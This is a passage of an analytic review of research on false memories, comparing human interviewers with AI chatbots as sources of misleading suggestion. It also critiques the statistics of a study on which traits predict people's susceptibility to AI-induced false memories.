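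Children may be different. Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests* reports that in the same kind of task, some of the 43 children aged 7 to 9 repeated the robots' wrong answers word for word. This is hard to reconcile with Buchanan's robot, which failed to mislead children, unless several robots that agree are more persuasive than one.

The robot results may also be out of date. Bilge Mutlu, a researcher in human–computer interaction, suggested in 2013 that robots avoid the misinformation effect because people aren't familiar with them and don't pick up cues from their behaviour. Many people now talk to a chatbot every day, so any protection that came from unfamiliarity has probably worn off.

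### Comparing the techniques one by one

Human interviewers and chatbots could differ in how they use the techniques that produce false memories. The evidence for these techniques is uneven, and most of it comes from studies of human interviewers.

| Technique or feature | Evidence from people | Evidence from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the false detail | Experiments | None that isolates it |
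| Confirmatory feedback | Experiments | One experiment |
| Authority | No link in three recent studies | Only related studies of labels, avatars and robots |
| Rapport | No link in three recent studies | Interviews with children, without false details |
| Tailoring to the person | Comparisons between studies | None |
| Patience | Indirect | Indirect |
| Consistency | Indirect | Indirect |
| Number of sessions | Implantation studies | None |

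Repetition clearly makes misinformation from people more effective. Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants watched a film of a burglary and a police chase, then met false details either once or three times. Three exposures misled them more than one, especially if the details came in different forms, such as speech and writing. The robbery experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of confirmation. A chatbot that writes, talks and makes pictures could combine forms more easily than a human interviewer.

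Feedback is the only technique that researchers have tested experimentally with both human interviewers and chatbots. Confirmation from a human interviewer increased false memories in the 2001 study that Chan and colleagues cite, and their own chatbot's comments added 9.6 percentage points. The two studies used different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether human or chatbot feedback has the stronger effect. In practice, a developer can completely remove confirmation from a pre-scripted chatbot, whereas Buchanan's interviewer gave affirmation despite a protocol meant to prevent suggestion.

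The evidence that an interviewer's authority matters a great deal is surprisingly weak. In *Social perceptions of misinformation sources and memory*, Shao (2026) ran three studies in which people answered questions with or without false information and rated the interviewer's competence, sociability and morality. The ratings were not linked to how accurately people remembered. People thought less of interviewers who gave them openly false information, but they still made the errors.

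In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot's appearance, whether human, mechanical or something in between, made no difference, even when the researchers drew attention to trust. In *Look into my eyes*, Hsu, Gross and colleagues (2023) found that adults remembered a video equally well with a human interviewer and with a human-looking avatar. Telling them that a computer or a person was operating the avatar did not change what they recalled. However, Hsu and colleagues planted no false details, and a hidden person always spoke for the avatar.

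People who distrust an AI at first may not remain wary of what it told them. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, found that 101 people were poor at remembering whether content had come from an AI or a human. A witness who discounts a chatbot's claim may later remember the claim but forget that it came from a chatbot. The robbery experiment can't show how posing as the police changes a chatbot's influence, because both of its chatbots did so.

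Rapport could make recall more or less accurate. The model's friendly questions made children's recall more accurate when the memory questions that followed were neutral. But people may be more willing to agree with an interviewer they like. In Buchanan's study, the human interviewer, whose false details did mislead the children, talked significantly more than the robot while building rapport but not at other stages. Shao's sociability ratings suggest the effect on errors is small in adults. No study seems to have tested a chatbot that builds rapport and then suggests something false, which is the case that matters for companion apps.

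A chatbot may gain more from tailoring than from any other technique, because after months of conversations it may already have the kind of personal details that were associated with more false memories in the mega-analysis. But no experiment has compared a chatbot's tailored false suggestions with generic ones. The generative chatbot tailored its replies only to the answer it had just received.

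A chatbot can be more patient than a person in one sense, because it can be designed not to interrupt. Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021), in *Protecting victim and witness statement*, cite research in which human interviewers waited only 2 to 10 seconds on average before interrupting a witness. Their own chatbot, which never interrupts, collected more accurate information than three other digital tools, but they didn't compare it with a person. In Sun and colleagues' study, ChatGPT left longer pauses than the students did (8.6 seconds against 3.5), but only because an assistant had to type in the answers.

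ChatGPT was less persistent than the students, who asked twice as many questions, and it stopped once a child had provided some information. Later systems can keep people talking. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) describes a study of 2,243 US adults in which a chatbot asked some of them up to three follow-up questions about their political views. Those participants wrote more than twice as many words as people in a standard survey, and their opinions became very slightly more extreme. This finding is about attitudes; for memory, the worry would be a chatbot that keeps asking for more detail about something that never happened, as the interviewers did in the mall study.

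A pre-scripted chatbot asks every witness the same questions in the same words, while human interviewers drift from their instructions. This consistency is usually considered an advantage, but it also means that an error in the script reaches every witness. If ten witnesses to a robbery use a chatbot whose questions wrongly imply that the robbers came by car, several may later describe a car, and a detective could mistake this for independent confirmation. Ten different officers would be less likely to all make the same mistake. Generative chatbots' replies vary more, but a false premise in their instructions would still reach every witness.

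The largest gap is in the number of sessions. Implantation studies usually involve two or three interviews, but people in the robbery experiment talked to the chatbot only once, for 10 to 20 minutes. So there is some evidence on how a model's suggestions affect memory over 25 questions in one sitting, but none on what happens when someone returns to the same false event week after week.

### Why 36.4% and 30.4% can't be compared

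The generative chatbot produced false memories at a rate of 36.4%, and human interviewers in the mega-analysis of implantation studies did so at a rate of 30.4%. Chan and colleagues discuss the 30.4% in their introduction but don't compare the two rates. For several reasons, the difference doesn't show that the chatbot is more effective than human interviewers.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because 36.4% is a share of answers and 30.4% is a share of people. Each chatbot user answered questions about five false details, while each person in the mega-analysis had one false event to accept or reject. Counting chatbot users instead of answers doesn't solve the problem. At least 72% of them were wrong about one or more details, but that figure would probably have been higher if the researchers had asked about ten details instead of five, even though the chatbot would have been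 no more persuasive.

The standards for counting a false memory were also very different. In the robbery experiment, any rating above the midpoint counted as a false memory of the robbers' car, whereas the mega-analysis also required mental images and added details. The robbery experiment had a control group that provided a baseline to subtract, but the mega-analysis had none for its 30.4%.

The most important difference was the task. The chatbot users had watched a robbery and only had to add a car or a knife to their memory of it, whereas someone who comes to remember a balloon ride that never took place has to construct the entire event. A human interviewer who asked the same five leading questions about the robbery might also have reached 36.4%, or 50%. We would need that figure to compare chatbots with human interviewers, but nobody has it.

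### The experiment that is missing

Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out a human-led group when they studied witness statements written with a GPT chatbot, because human interviewers differ in behaviour and procedure, which would have made it harder to isolate the chatbot's effects. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a direct comparison has to deal with these differences, and the best way is to keep everything else the same.

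Participants could watch the robbery film and then answer questions in a chat window. For each person, the program would pick five of ten critical details at random and ask misleading questions about them. It would ask neutral questions about the other five, to show how often that person makes errors without any suggestion. The four groups would differ in who was on the other end and who wrote the replies:

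| Group | Interviewer | Comments on each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted person | Human | Chosen from a fixed list |
| Scripted chatbot | Program | The same list, by the same rules |
| Improvising person | Human | Written by the interviewer |
| Improvising chatbot | Language model | Written by the model |

Participants would know whether they were talking to a person or a program. Because the scripted person and the scripted chatbot would send the same words after the same delay, any difference in their results would come from what participants believed about the interviewer. The improvising person and the improvising model would have the same instructions to support the false details and the same length limit, so comparing them would show which is better at adapting a suggestion to the individual.

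The memory test should ask whether people saw each detail in the film, learned it from the interviewer, or both. Half of the participants should take it the same day and again a week later, and the other half only after a week, so that an earlier test can't distort everyone's results at one week.

How many people would this take? The robbery experiment offers a starting point. Out of five false details, people accepted 1.82 on average with the generative chatbot (standard deviation 1.24) and 1.34 with the pre-scripted one (1.28). The difference is 0.48 and the combined standard deviation is about 1.26, so the standardised effect is

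d = 0.48 / 1.26 ≈ 0.38.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / 0.145 ≈ 108.

The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation brings the required sample to about 110 people per group, or 440 for all four. Chan and colleagues had 50 per group, which gives a slightly less than 50% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.38.

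I would treat 110 as a minimum. The published result was only just significant, and such results tend to overestimate the true effect. The difference between a person and a chatbot that both give feedback could also easily be smaller than the difference between feedback and no feedback. If it were half as large, each group would need about 430 people. Showing that the two are equally suggestive would also take a large sample, because a small experiment could miss a real difference.

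People questioned by the same human interviewer tend to give more similar results than people questioned by different interviewers. Suppose ten interviewers each question 11 people, and 5% of the variation in scores comes from the interviewer. Those 110 people then provide about as much information as 73 independent ones. Using many interviewers with a few participants each, and more than one language model, would reduce the risk that the result only describes one unusually persuasive person or program.

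This design covers typed conversations in a single sitting. A face-to-face interviewer can nod and smile, and Buchanan's results suggest that this is part of what makes people suggestible, so a later version should use speech and video. Another version should repeat the interview three times over several weeks, since that is how human interviewers implanted false memories of whole events.

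## Traits that predict suggestibility with human interviewers and texts

Misleading information affects some people much more than others. In *Individual differences in false memory from misinformation*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2010) showed 436 Chinese students two slideshows and then gave them written accounts with 24 false details. The students later accepted 32% of those details on average, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 88%. Researchers have tested dozens of traits that might explain this variation. Age and reasoning ability explain some of it, but most personality traits have not reliably predicted errors.

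### The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale

The standard test of how people respond to suggestive questioning is the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which the forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson introduced in the 1980s. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* outlines the model behind it. People accept a suggestion when they are unsure of the answer, trust the interviewer and think they ought to know. The test has five steps:

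1. An examiner reads out a short story. The person repeats as much of it as they can and gets a point for each correct detail, up to 40.
2. About 50 minutes pass, and the person usually recalls the story again.
3. The examiner asks 20 questions about the story, of which five are neutral and 15 are misleading.
4. The examiner tells the person that they have made some mistakes and should try to be more accurate.
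5. The examiner asks the same 20 questions again.

One of the misleading questions in *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* is whether the boy's bicycle got damaged when it fell to the ground.

Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues (2021) explain the two main scores in *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions*. Yield is the number of misleading questions the person goes along with in the first round, from 0 to 15. Shift is the number of answers they change after the criticism, from 0 to 20. Total suggestibility is the sum of the two scores.

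Suppose a hypothetical witness accepts seven suggestions in the first round, so her Yield is 7. After the criticism she gives in on four questions she had resisted, takes back one suggestion she had accepted and changes one neutral answer. These six changes make her Shift 6 and her total 13. The encyclopedia entry *Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* gives averages for 195 people:

| Score | The witness | Average | Standard deviation |
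|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 7 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Shift | 6 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Total | 13 | 8.5 | 4.3 |

Her total is about one standard deviation above average, higher than roughly 85% of people would score. But she might score quite differently on another day. The same entry gives a correlation of 0.55 between a first and a second test. If that applies to the total, her second score would probably fall between 4 and 18. *Revisiting the domain of suggestion* (Stein, Faerman and colleagues, 2025) found a higher correlation of 0.86 between two versions of the scale, in four samples totaling 141 people. That would narrow the range to about 8 to 17.

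In a study of 560 students, Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021) confirmed that Yield (accepting leading questions) and Shift (changing answers when challenged) measure different things, and that some people score high on one and low on the other (*Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*).

Neither score shows whether the person has a false memory because, as Stein and colleagues note, the scale mostly can't distinguish compliance from a real change in memory. The scores also depend on how people feel about themselves at the time. In *Reducing interrogative suggestibility*, Szpitalak and Polczyk (2020) had people write down their greatest achievements and then gave them invented praise. Praise for their memory lowered both scores, while praise for their independent judgement lowered only Shift.

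The scale also doesn't measure suggestibility in general. Stein and colleagues combined 13 correlations between indirect tests of this kind and tests of response to open suggestions, such as a hypnotist telling someone that their arm is too stiff to bend. The average correlation was 0.07. Someone who is easy to hypnotise is therefore not much more likely than anyone else to accept a leading question.

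### Compliance, anxiety and false confessions

Compliance means going along with someone while privately knowing better. Gudjonsson measured it with a separate questionnaire of 20 true/false statements, such as "I give in easily to people when I am pressured". Most of the evidence on what the two tests predict is about false confessions.

Otgaar and colleagues pooled experiments in which researchers wrongly accused students of crashing a computer by touching a forbidden key. Students who signed a confession scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on suggestibility than those who refused (95% range 0.10 to 0.55). The difference in compliance was 0.12 and could easily be due to chance.

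In studies of suspects and prisoners, the differences were much larger. People who said they had once confessed falsely scored 1.09 standard deviations higher on suggestibility and 1.28 higher on compliance than the comparison groups. But some of those groups consisted of suspects who had resisted police questioning, who would be expected to score low. The largest study, of Icelandic prisoners, had a more ordinary comparison group. Total suggestibility averaged 9.0 among the 58 who reported a false confession and 9.4 among 213 others. Nobody could check whether the confessions were false. Otgaar and colleagues call the link with suggestibility unequivocal, but the better-controlled evidence supports only a small link.

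The confessions most relevant to memory are those that people come to believe. Otgaar and colleagues give an average difference in suggestibility of 0.00 between students who believed their confession and those who did not. This is the average of two opposite results, 0.42 in a study of 219 students and −0.42 in a study of 34. Weighting the studies by size would give about 0.3, so it is still unclear whether more suggestible people are more likely to believe their confessions.

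There is less evidence on anxiety. In *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013) measured neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, in 249 Dutch soldiers, but did not report it as a predictor of false memory. The evidence on low self-esteem is mixed. *A systematic review on the relationship between self-esteem and interrogative suggestibility* covers nine studies, four of which found no significant correlation between the two.

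### Childhood and old age

Children are generally more suggestible than adults. *Interrogative suggestibility in children and its relationship with memory and vocabulary* tested 160 children aged 6, 8, 10 or 12 on the Gudjonsson scale. Their Yield and total scores fell with age but were higher than those of adults. Children with better memories had lower total scores from the age of 8, but memory made no significant difference at age 6.

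According to Brassil and colleagues, language skills predict suggestibility fairly consistently among children of the same age, but intelligence and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) do so only in some studies.

Children also have an advantage over adults because they know less about how events usually unfold, which makes them less likely to fill a gap in memory with what normally happens. *Semantic and episodic processes differently predict false memories in the DRM task* reports that young children typically don't make the errors on word lists that are common among adults. A 6-year-old may therefore be easy to mislead with a question but unlikely to falsely remember "sleep" after studying "bed" and "tired".

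Brassil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which misinformation affected people over 65 moderately more than younger adults. Older people have more trouble working out where a detail came from, especially if they do poorly on tests of frontal-lobe function. Some of the age difference may therefore come from a decline in particular abilities, and many older people do not experience that decline.

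### Reasoning, perception and working memory

Zhu and colleagues' experiment is the largest source of evidence on ability. The students watched two slideshows, one about a car break-in and the other about a stolen wallet. Half an hour later, they read what they believed was an eyewitness's account of each story, containing 12 false details. They then answered questions with three options: the true detail, the suggested one and a new wrong one. Afterwards they said where they had learned each answer. They also took a range of ability tests over eight months.

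The table shows how each test correlates with two kinds of error. In the first, the student chose a suggested detail. In the second, the student also said they had seen that detail in the slides. A negative correlation means that students with better scores made fewer errors.

| Test | Chose the suggested detail | Also said they saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern puzzles | −0.35 | −0.23 |
| Non-verbal intelligence | −0.29 | −0.18 |
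| Matching line drawings | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Spotting changes in pictures | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| Naming piano notes | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Recognising facial expressions | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Recalling pictures | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| Working memory | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Remembering faces | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Verbal intelligence | −0.13 | −0.10 |

Ability tests predicted who would give a wrong answer better than who would have a false memory in the full sense. The best combination of tests explained 15% of the variation in wrong answers but only 6% of the variation in false memories. Part of this difference may be statistical, because false memories were rare (12% on average), which left less variation to explain.

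Zhu and colleagues think they underestimated the role of intelligence because their students came from a leading university and had an average IQ of about 120. That is plausible, but the result for piano notes suggests a reason they might have overestimated it. An ear for pitch seems unlikely to help anyone remember which hand a thief used. Perhaps students who made an effort did better on everything, including the memory test, in which case some of these correlations reflect motivation rather than ability.

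Brassil and colleagues reviewed the eligible research of this type on adults, nine studies with 23 findings. In 21 of the findings, people with higher ability were less susceptible, at least to some extent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 11 of the 23 findings come from Zhu and colleagues' sample. Of the other 12, two found no link and five found one only in certain conditions or analyses. In one study, working memory helped only people who thought they had taken a drug that sharpens the mind. The remaining five findings were clear, and came from studies of 38, 75 and 219 people.

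The correlation between working memory and errors also weakens as samples grow, from −0.35 among 38 people to −0.25 among 75 and −0.17 among the 436 studied by Zhu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues used a different test, which may explain some of the decrease, but small studies are also often published because they happened to find large effects. Vocabulary had no link with misinformation errors in the largest study in the review, which had 1,165 participants.

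There is some evidence from outside the laboratory that people with weaker reasoning ability are more suggestible. Lommen and colleagues interviewed soldiers two months after a deployment to Afghanistan and mentioned an event that had never happened. The soldiers said at the time that they had not experienced it. Seven months later, 26% reported that they had. Soldiers with lower cognitive ability were more likely to do so. So were those who had both high arousal and many stressful experiences on deployment, though this study is the only evidence for that finding.

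### How well people remembered the event

There is only modest evidence that having a good memory makes people lastingly harder to mislead, as it should if suggestions mostly fill gaps in memory. Zhu and colleagues found that memory tests did not improve their prediction of suggestibility once they had accounted for reasoning and perception. Brassil and colleagues describe a study of 264 people in which those who recalled their own lives in more specific detail resisted leading questions better right after a film, but not a week later. In *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested recall of word lists and found that people with more specific memories recalled more of the words they had studied and fewer words they had not.

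A good memory may also make misinformation easier to absorb. Nichols and Loftus (2019), in *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?*, discuss the idea that people who absorb a film well also absorb the misleading account of it well, while people with poor memories take in little of either. If so, both groups would make a moderate number of errors, and a study would find no correlation between memory and errors even though memory matters at both stages.

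The finding mentioned earlier, that misinformation affects even people with exceptional autobiographical memory, comes from a 2013 study by Lawrence Patihis and colleagues. Brassil and colleagues urge caution in applying it to everyone else, because such people are very rare and their brains may work differently. Their ability is also largely limited to their own lives, while the misinformation test is about events they only watched. The ability involves extraordinary retrieval, according to the review *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, but retrieval can't recover a detail the person never noticed.

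Sleep loss, though a temporary state rather than a trait, may also weaken the original memory. In a 2014 experiment by Steven Frenda and colleagues, people who went a night without sleep before seeing an event adopted more misinformation about it. Losing sleep after the event had no significant effect. The result fits the idea that tired people take in less of what they see, but it needs more replication.

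### Dissociation, imagination and personality

Psychologists long expected imaginative people to be the most vulnerable, because they would form the clearest pictures of things that never happened. Nichols and Loftus tested this with 373 students in California, who attended three weekly sessions. There were three tasks, though not every student completed them all. For one task, students watched a film about a thieving electrician and read a misleading account of it. For another, they studied word lists. For the third, they heard instructions for simple actions, such as faking a sneeze, and performed or imagined some of them. A week later they imagined many actions, and a week after that they said which ones they had performed in the first session.

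The table shows how strongly several traits correlated with false memories in each task. Dissociation is a tendency towards lapses in awareness, such as feeling detached from oneself. Absorption is a tendency to become completely caught up in an experience.

| Trait | Misleading account | Word lists | Imagined actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissociation | 0.01 | −0.06 | **0.20** |
| Absorption | −0.01 | −0.05 | **0.15** |
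| Fantasy proneness | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Vivid imagery | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 | −0.03 | **−0.14** |
| Openness | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Only the correlations in bold are statistically significant. For the misleading account, Nichols and Loftus calculated 40 correlations, using 20 personal measures and two definitions of a false memory. About two should have been significant by chance, but none was.

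Earlier studies had linked misinformation errors to vivid imagery, dissociation, openness and agreeableness. Nichols and Loftus attribute some of these results to lenient statistics. One study of imagery, for example, compared people who accepted all three false details with everyone else, a method that can produce differences where none exist.

Dissociation looks like a more promising predictor, since two implantation studies from around 2000 also found that people prone to it were more likely to remember an invented childhood event. But Nichols and Loftus's students with high dissociation scores were also more likely to say they had performed actions that they really had performed (r = 0.13), so they may just have been readier to say "I did that". Studies of extraversion contradict each other. One experiment found that introverts were more susceptible when the interviewer was an extravert,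 while another found that extraverts were more susceptible.

A few traits did predict how confident people were in their false answers. More conscientious students tended to be more confident (r = 0.19), and students more prone to dissociation tended to be less confident (r = −0.16). A conscientious witness may therefore sound more reliable than others without being any more reliable.

These results rule out strong links more convincingly than weak ones, because each student read only four false details. Zhu and colleagues' test, with 24 details, had a reliability of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test with four details of the same quality would have a reliability of about 0.35. With that reliability, a true correlation of 0.15 would appear as about 0.09, which would usually go undetected even in a study of 300 people.

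In a second paper, Zhu and colleagues reported that students were especially susceptible if they combined low cognitive ability with traits such as high cooperativeness and little fear of what others thought of them. With so many possible combinations of traits, some will look important by chance, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Is there a false-memory type?

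As mentioned earlier, people who make errors in one procedure often don't in another, which counts against a general proneness to false memories. The correlations between tasks are close to zero:

| Study | Tasks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ost and colleagues, 120 people | Misinformation and word lists | −0.01 on average |
| Nichols and Loftus | Misinformation and word lists | 0.11 to 0.17 |
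| Nichols and Loftus | Misinformation and imagined actions | −0.12 to 0.15 |
| Nichols and Loftus | Word lists and imagined actions | −0.02 to 0.19 |
| *Age-related changes*, older adults | Misinformation and word lists | −0.13 |

The first row comes from *False Memory ≠ False Memory* (Ost, Blank and colleagues, 2013), and the last from *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks*. Nichols and Loftus also cite two 2018 studies that combined misinformation, word lists and suggestions of a false event. Neither found any correlation among the three.

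Unreliable tests can't fully explain these low correlations. Correcting a correlation of 0.14 for the estimated reliability of the misinformation task (0.35) and the published reliability of the word lists (0.67) would raise it to about 0.3, so the two kinds of error would share less than 10% of their variation. People are also much more consistent within a task. In one study, word-list errors correlated at 0.76 with errors on a second test two weeks later. In Zhu and colleagues' study, students who were misled more about one slideshow tended to be misled more about the other (r = 0.58).

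Some traits increase one kind of memory error but not another. Children are more open to leading questions than adults but make fewer word-list errors. People who enjoy effortful thinking made more word-list errors in several studies, perhaps because they form more connections between the words, but Nichols and Loftus did not find them easier to mislead about a film.

The best evidence for a general trait comes from people who report highly improbable experiences, such as being abducted by aliens or remembering past lives. They falsely remember more words as being on these lists than others do. In another study, the 32% of children who came to remember an invented event also made more word-list errors than the rest. Perhaps the tasks are related only among the most error-prone people. Similar tasks may also depend on the same narrower skill. In *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring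 Underlie False Recognition*, Ball, Robison and colleagues (2021) attribute two kinds of word-memory error to differences in how well people use one memory to rule out another.

An apparent general susceptibility to false memories may also just be a tendency to say yes. In the study of older adults, false memories on one word task were unrelated to those on another (r = 0.04), but people who wrongly recognised completely new words in one task tended to do so in the other (r = 0.31).

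### Traits compared with technique

What an interviewer or a text tells someone predicts their false memories much better than their traits do. Zhu and colleagues' four best predictors explained 15% of the variation in how misled students were. Using them to guess whether a student was more or less misled than average would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The effects are easier to compare in percentage points:

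| Comparison | Difference in errors |
|---|---|
| Low and high scorers on Zhu and colleagues' best predictors | 14 points |
| Suggested and unsuggested wrong answers (Zhu and colleagues) | 24 points |
| Misled and control details (Nichols and Loftus) | 37 points |
| Actions imagined five times and never (Nichols and Loftus) | 13 points |

The first row compares students one standard deviation below average with those one standard deviation above, which is a wide gap in ability. The last row shows how often students claimed to have performed actions they had not heard about in the first session. Those claims rose from 3% to 16% after five imaginings, a change nearly as large as the gap between low and high scorers. In Nichols and Loftus's study, 19 traits together did not explain a significant share of the misinformation errors.

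The students in Zhu and colleagues' study were fairly consistent across the two slideshows, but the ability tests account for only a small part of that consistency. Some of the rest could come from a trait that nobody has measured, or from attention or tiredness, since the students saw both slideshows in the same session.

Nichols and Loftus describe a 2014 US case in which an expert witness argued that a woman was unlikely to have false memories of abuse because she had scored low on the Gudjonsson scale. They objected that no published evidence showed the scale predicts other types of false memory. Stein and colleagues cite a 2022 publication as evidence that it does, but even a real correlation of the size typical in this field would be of very little use in judging one woman's memories. Nichols and Loftus also worry that therapists might feel free to use a risky technique on any client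 with a low score.

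## Traits that predict susceptibility to AI suggestion

No experiment has yet shown that a particular trait reliably makes people more susceptible to false suggestions from an AI system, though several have measured traits. In the abstract of their robbery study, Chan and colleagues report that people had more false memories if they were less familiar with chatbots, more familiar with AI technology or more interested in crime investigations. The evidence for all three findings is weaker than the abstract suggests.

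### The regression behind the claims

All three findings come from one regression, a statistical model that estimates how each trait relates to false memories when the other traits stay the same. The table shows nine of the model's 17 coefficients, including all three that were significant. The ratios and ranges are calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

| Predictor | Estimate | Ratio per point | 95% range of the ratio | p-value |
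|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience with chatbots | −0.649 | 0.52 | 0.37 to 0.75 | 0.0003 |
| Experience with AI | 0.559 | 1.75 | 1.25 to 2.44 | 0.001 |
| Interest in crime | 0.225 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.49 | 0.012 |
| Positive attitude to AI | 0.281 | 1.32 | 0.92 to 1.91 | 0.13 |
| Men compared with women | −0.422 | 0.66 | 0.35 to 1.23 | 0.19 |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | −0.138 | 0.87 | 0.70 to 1.09 | 0.22 |
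| Age, per year | −0.013 | 0.99 | 0.96 to 1.01 | 0.29 |
| Education | 0.111 | 1.12 | 0.90 to 1.38 | 0.30 |
| Trust in the AI | 0.151 | 1.16 | 0.82 to 1.65 | 0.40 |

Converting the estimates to ratios is correct only for some types of model. Chan and colleagues report using the lme4 software package but don't say which type of model they fitted. They published z-values, and lme4 gives t-values for ordinary linear models, so they probably fitted a model of counts or yes/no outcomes. Estimates from such models are normally logarithms of ratios, so taking the exponential of 0.559 gives a ratio of 1.75.

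It is less clear whether the 1.75 multiplies the rate of false memories, as it would in a model of counts, or the odds, as it would in a model of yes/no answers. Starting from the generative chatbot group's 36.4%, one more point of experience with AI would raise the rate to about 64% if the 1.75 multiplies the rate, and to about 50% if it multiplies the odds.

It is also unclear how many people the regression covers. Three of the predictors are ratings of the AI (whether people trusted it, found it empathetic and would recommend it), but the control group had no AI interviewer to rate. The standard error for gender is 0.32, whereas 200 people with five answers each should give roughly 0.14 to 0.21. An error of 0.32 would fit a sample of 50 to 100 people, or a cruder outcome such as whether a person had any false memory. A sample of that size would be far too small for a regression with 17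 coefficients.

### Age, gender and education

Before the experiment, Chan and colleagues registered the hypothesis that factors such as age, gender and education moderate the effect of conversational agents on false memories. None of these three was significant, but the researchers still write that their findings support the hypothesis, because other individual factors were significant. The wording "factors such as" allows that reading, but almost any result would then have supported the hypothesis.

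The regression doesn't rule out an effect of these traits either. For a participant 20 years older than another, the 95% range runs from about half the younger participant's risk to a quarter above it.

A more basic problem is that the published regression doesn't test moderation, which is whether a trait or circumstance makes an effect larger or smaller. To show that interest in crime makes the chatbot's effect larger, the researchers would have to find a stronger link between that interest and errors among people who talked to the chatbot than among people who had no interview. The table doesn't include that comparison. People who follow crime stories may expect robbers to have a getaway car, and they could make that error without any chatbot.

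Another weakness is that participants answered the questions about their experience and attitudes at the end of the first session, after the interview and the memory test. Someone who has just spent 15 minutes with a police chatbot may rate their experience with chatbots differently from someone who has just filled in a form. Asking these questions before the film would have avoided this.

### Which findings survive a correction

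If no trait mattered and the 17 tests were independent, there would be a 58% chance of at least one significant result at the usual threshold of 0.05. The simplest correction divides that threshold by 17, which gives about 0.003. Both experience results meet the corrected threshold, but interest in crime, with a p-value of 0.012, does not. It also misses the threshold of about 0.009 under the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method.

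The p-value for experience with chatbots is 0.00341 in the paper's text and 0.000341 in its table. The table must be right, because a z-value of −3.58 corresponds to the smaller number. At 0.00341, the result would have narrowly failed the strict correction.

### Why two kinds of experience point in opposite directions

Oddly, experience with chatbots protects people, while general experience with AI makes them more vulnerable. Chan and colleagues suggest that people who rarely use chatbots are less sceptical of their replies, and that general familiarity with AI doesn't teach people that language models make things up. This could explain why general experience with AI doesn't protect people, but it doesn't explain well why such experience would make them more vulnerable.

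The opposite signs may instead come from putting two closely related measures into the same regression. In a simple linear version with two standardised measures, the coefficient of the first is

b₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²),

where r₁ and r₂ are the measures' own correlations with false memories and ρ is their correlation with each other. Suppose experience with AI correlates at 0.10 with false memories, experience with chatbots at −0.10, and the two at 0.8 with each other. Neither link with false memories would be significant on its own in a sample of 200. But the first coefficient is (0.10 + 0.08) / 0.36 = 0.5 and the second is −0.5, and both would be highly significant.

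Overlap between the two measures changes what their coefficients mean, because each now describes people whose two answers differ. If the two kinds of experience usually go together, there may be few such people, and a handful of unusual respondents could determine both results. Overlap doesn't automatically produce false positives, though, because the standard errors allow for it.

In the published estimates, risk depends heavily on this mismatch. Scoring one point higher on both measures gives a combined estimate of 0.559 − 0.649 = −0.09, or a ratio of 0.91, which is almost no difference. But if one person rates their experience with AI a 4 and with chatbots a 3, and another gives the same ratings the other way round, the regression puts the first person's risk at more than three times the second's, which is a huge difference to base on two vague questions about experience.

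Anyone could test this with the public data by entering each measure into the analysis separately. If experience with AI is still associated with more false memories when entered alone, Chan and colleagues' explanation is worth testing properly. If both associations nearly disappear, there is little to explain.

### Trust and familiarity in the other AI experiments

The finding about chatbot experience is compatible with the accident-summary experiment, in which Sim and colleagues found that neither chatbot use nor trust in AI made a significant difference. People who often use chatbots probably also have more experience with AI in general, and the robbery regression implies almost no difference in risk for them. Neither result gives reason to expect regular users to be safer.

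Neuroscience News reports the null result as showing that trust and familiarity did not protect people from false memories. The experiment could have detected a very strong protective effect, but not a modest one. Each person answered only one question about the false detail, and some were right by luck, so the answer is a poor measure of how suggestible that person is.

A measure of suggestibility based on a single detail, if that detail were as good as those in Zhu and colleagues' test, would have a reliability of only about 0.12. A true correlation of 0.3 between a trait and suggestibility would then appear as about 0.10. Detecting a correlation that small would take around 750 misled people, but Sim and colleagues had about 160.

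According to Hedrih, participants in the experiment with the misleading conversation about an article rated their familiarity with AI, their general, visual and verbal memory, and their distrust of official information. Hedrih doesn't identify any of these as a predictor of false memories, and neither do Pataranutaporn and colleagues in their abstract. With 36 people in the misleading chatbot group, a correlation within that group would have to be about 0.45 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is stronger than the link between false memories and any of the ability tests in Zhu and colleagues' study. Pataranutaporn and colleagues have posted their data and a separate analysis of moderators.

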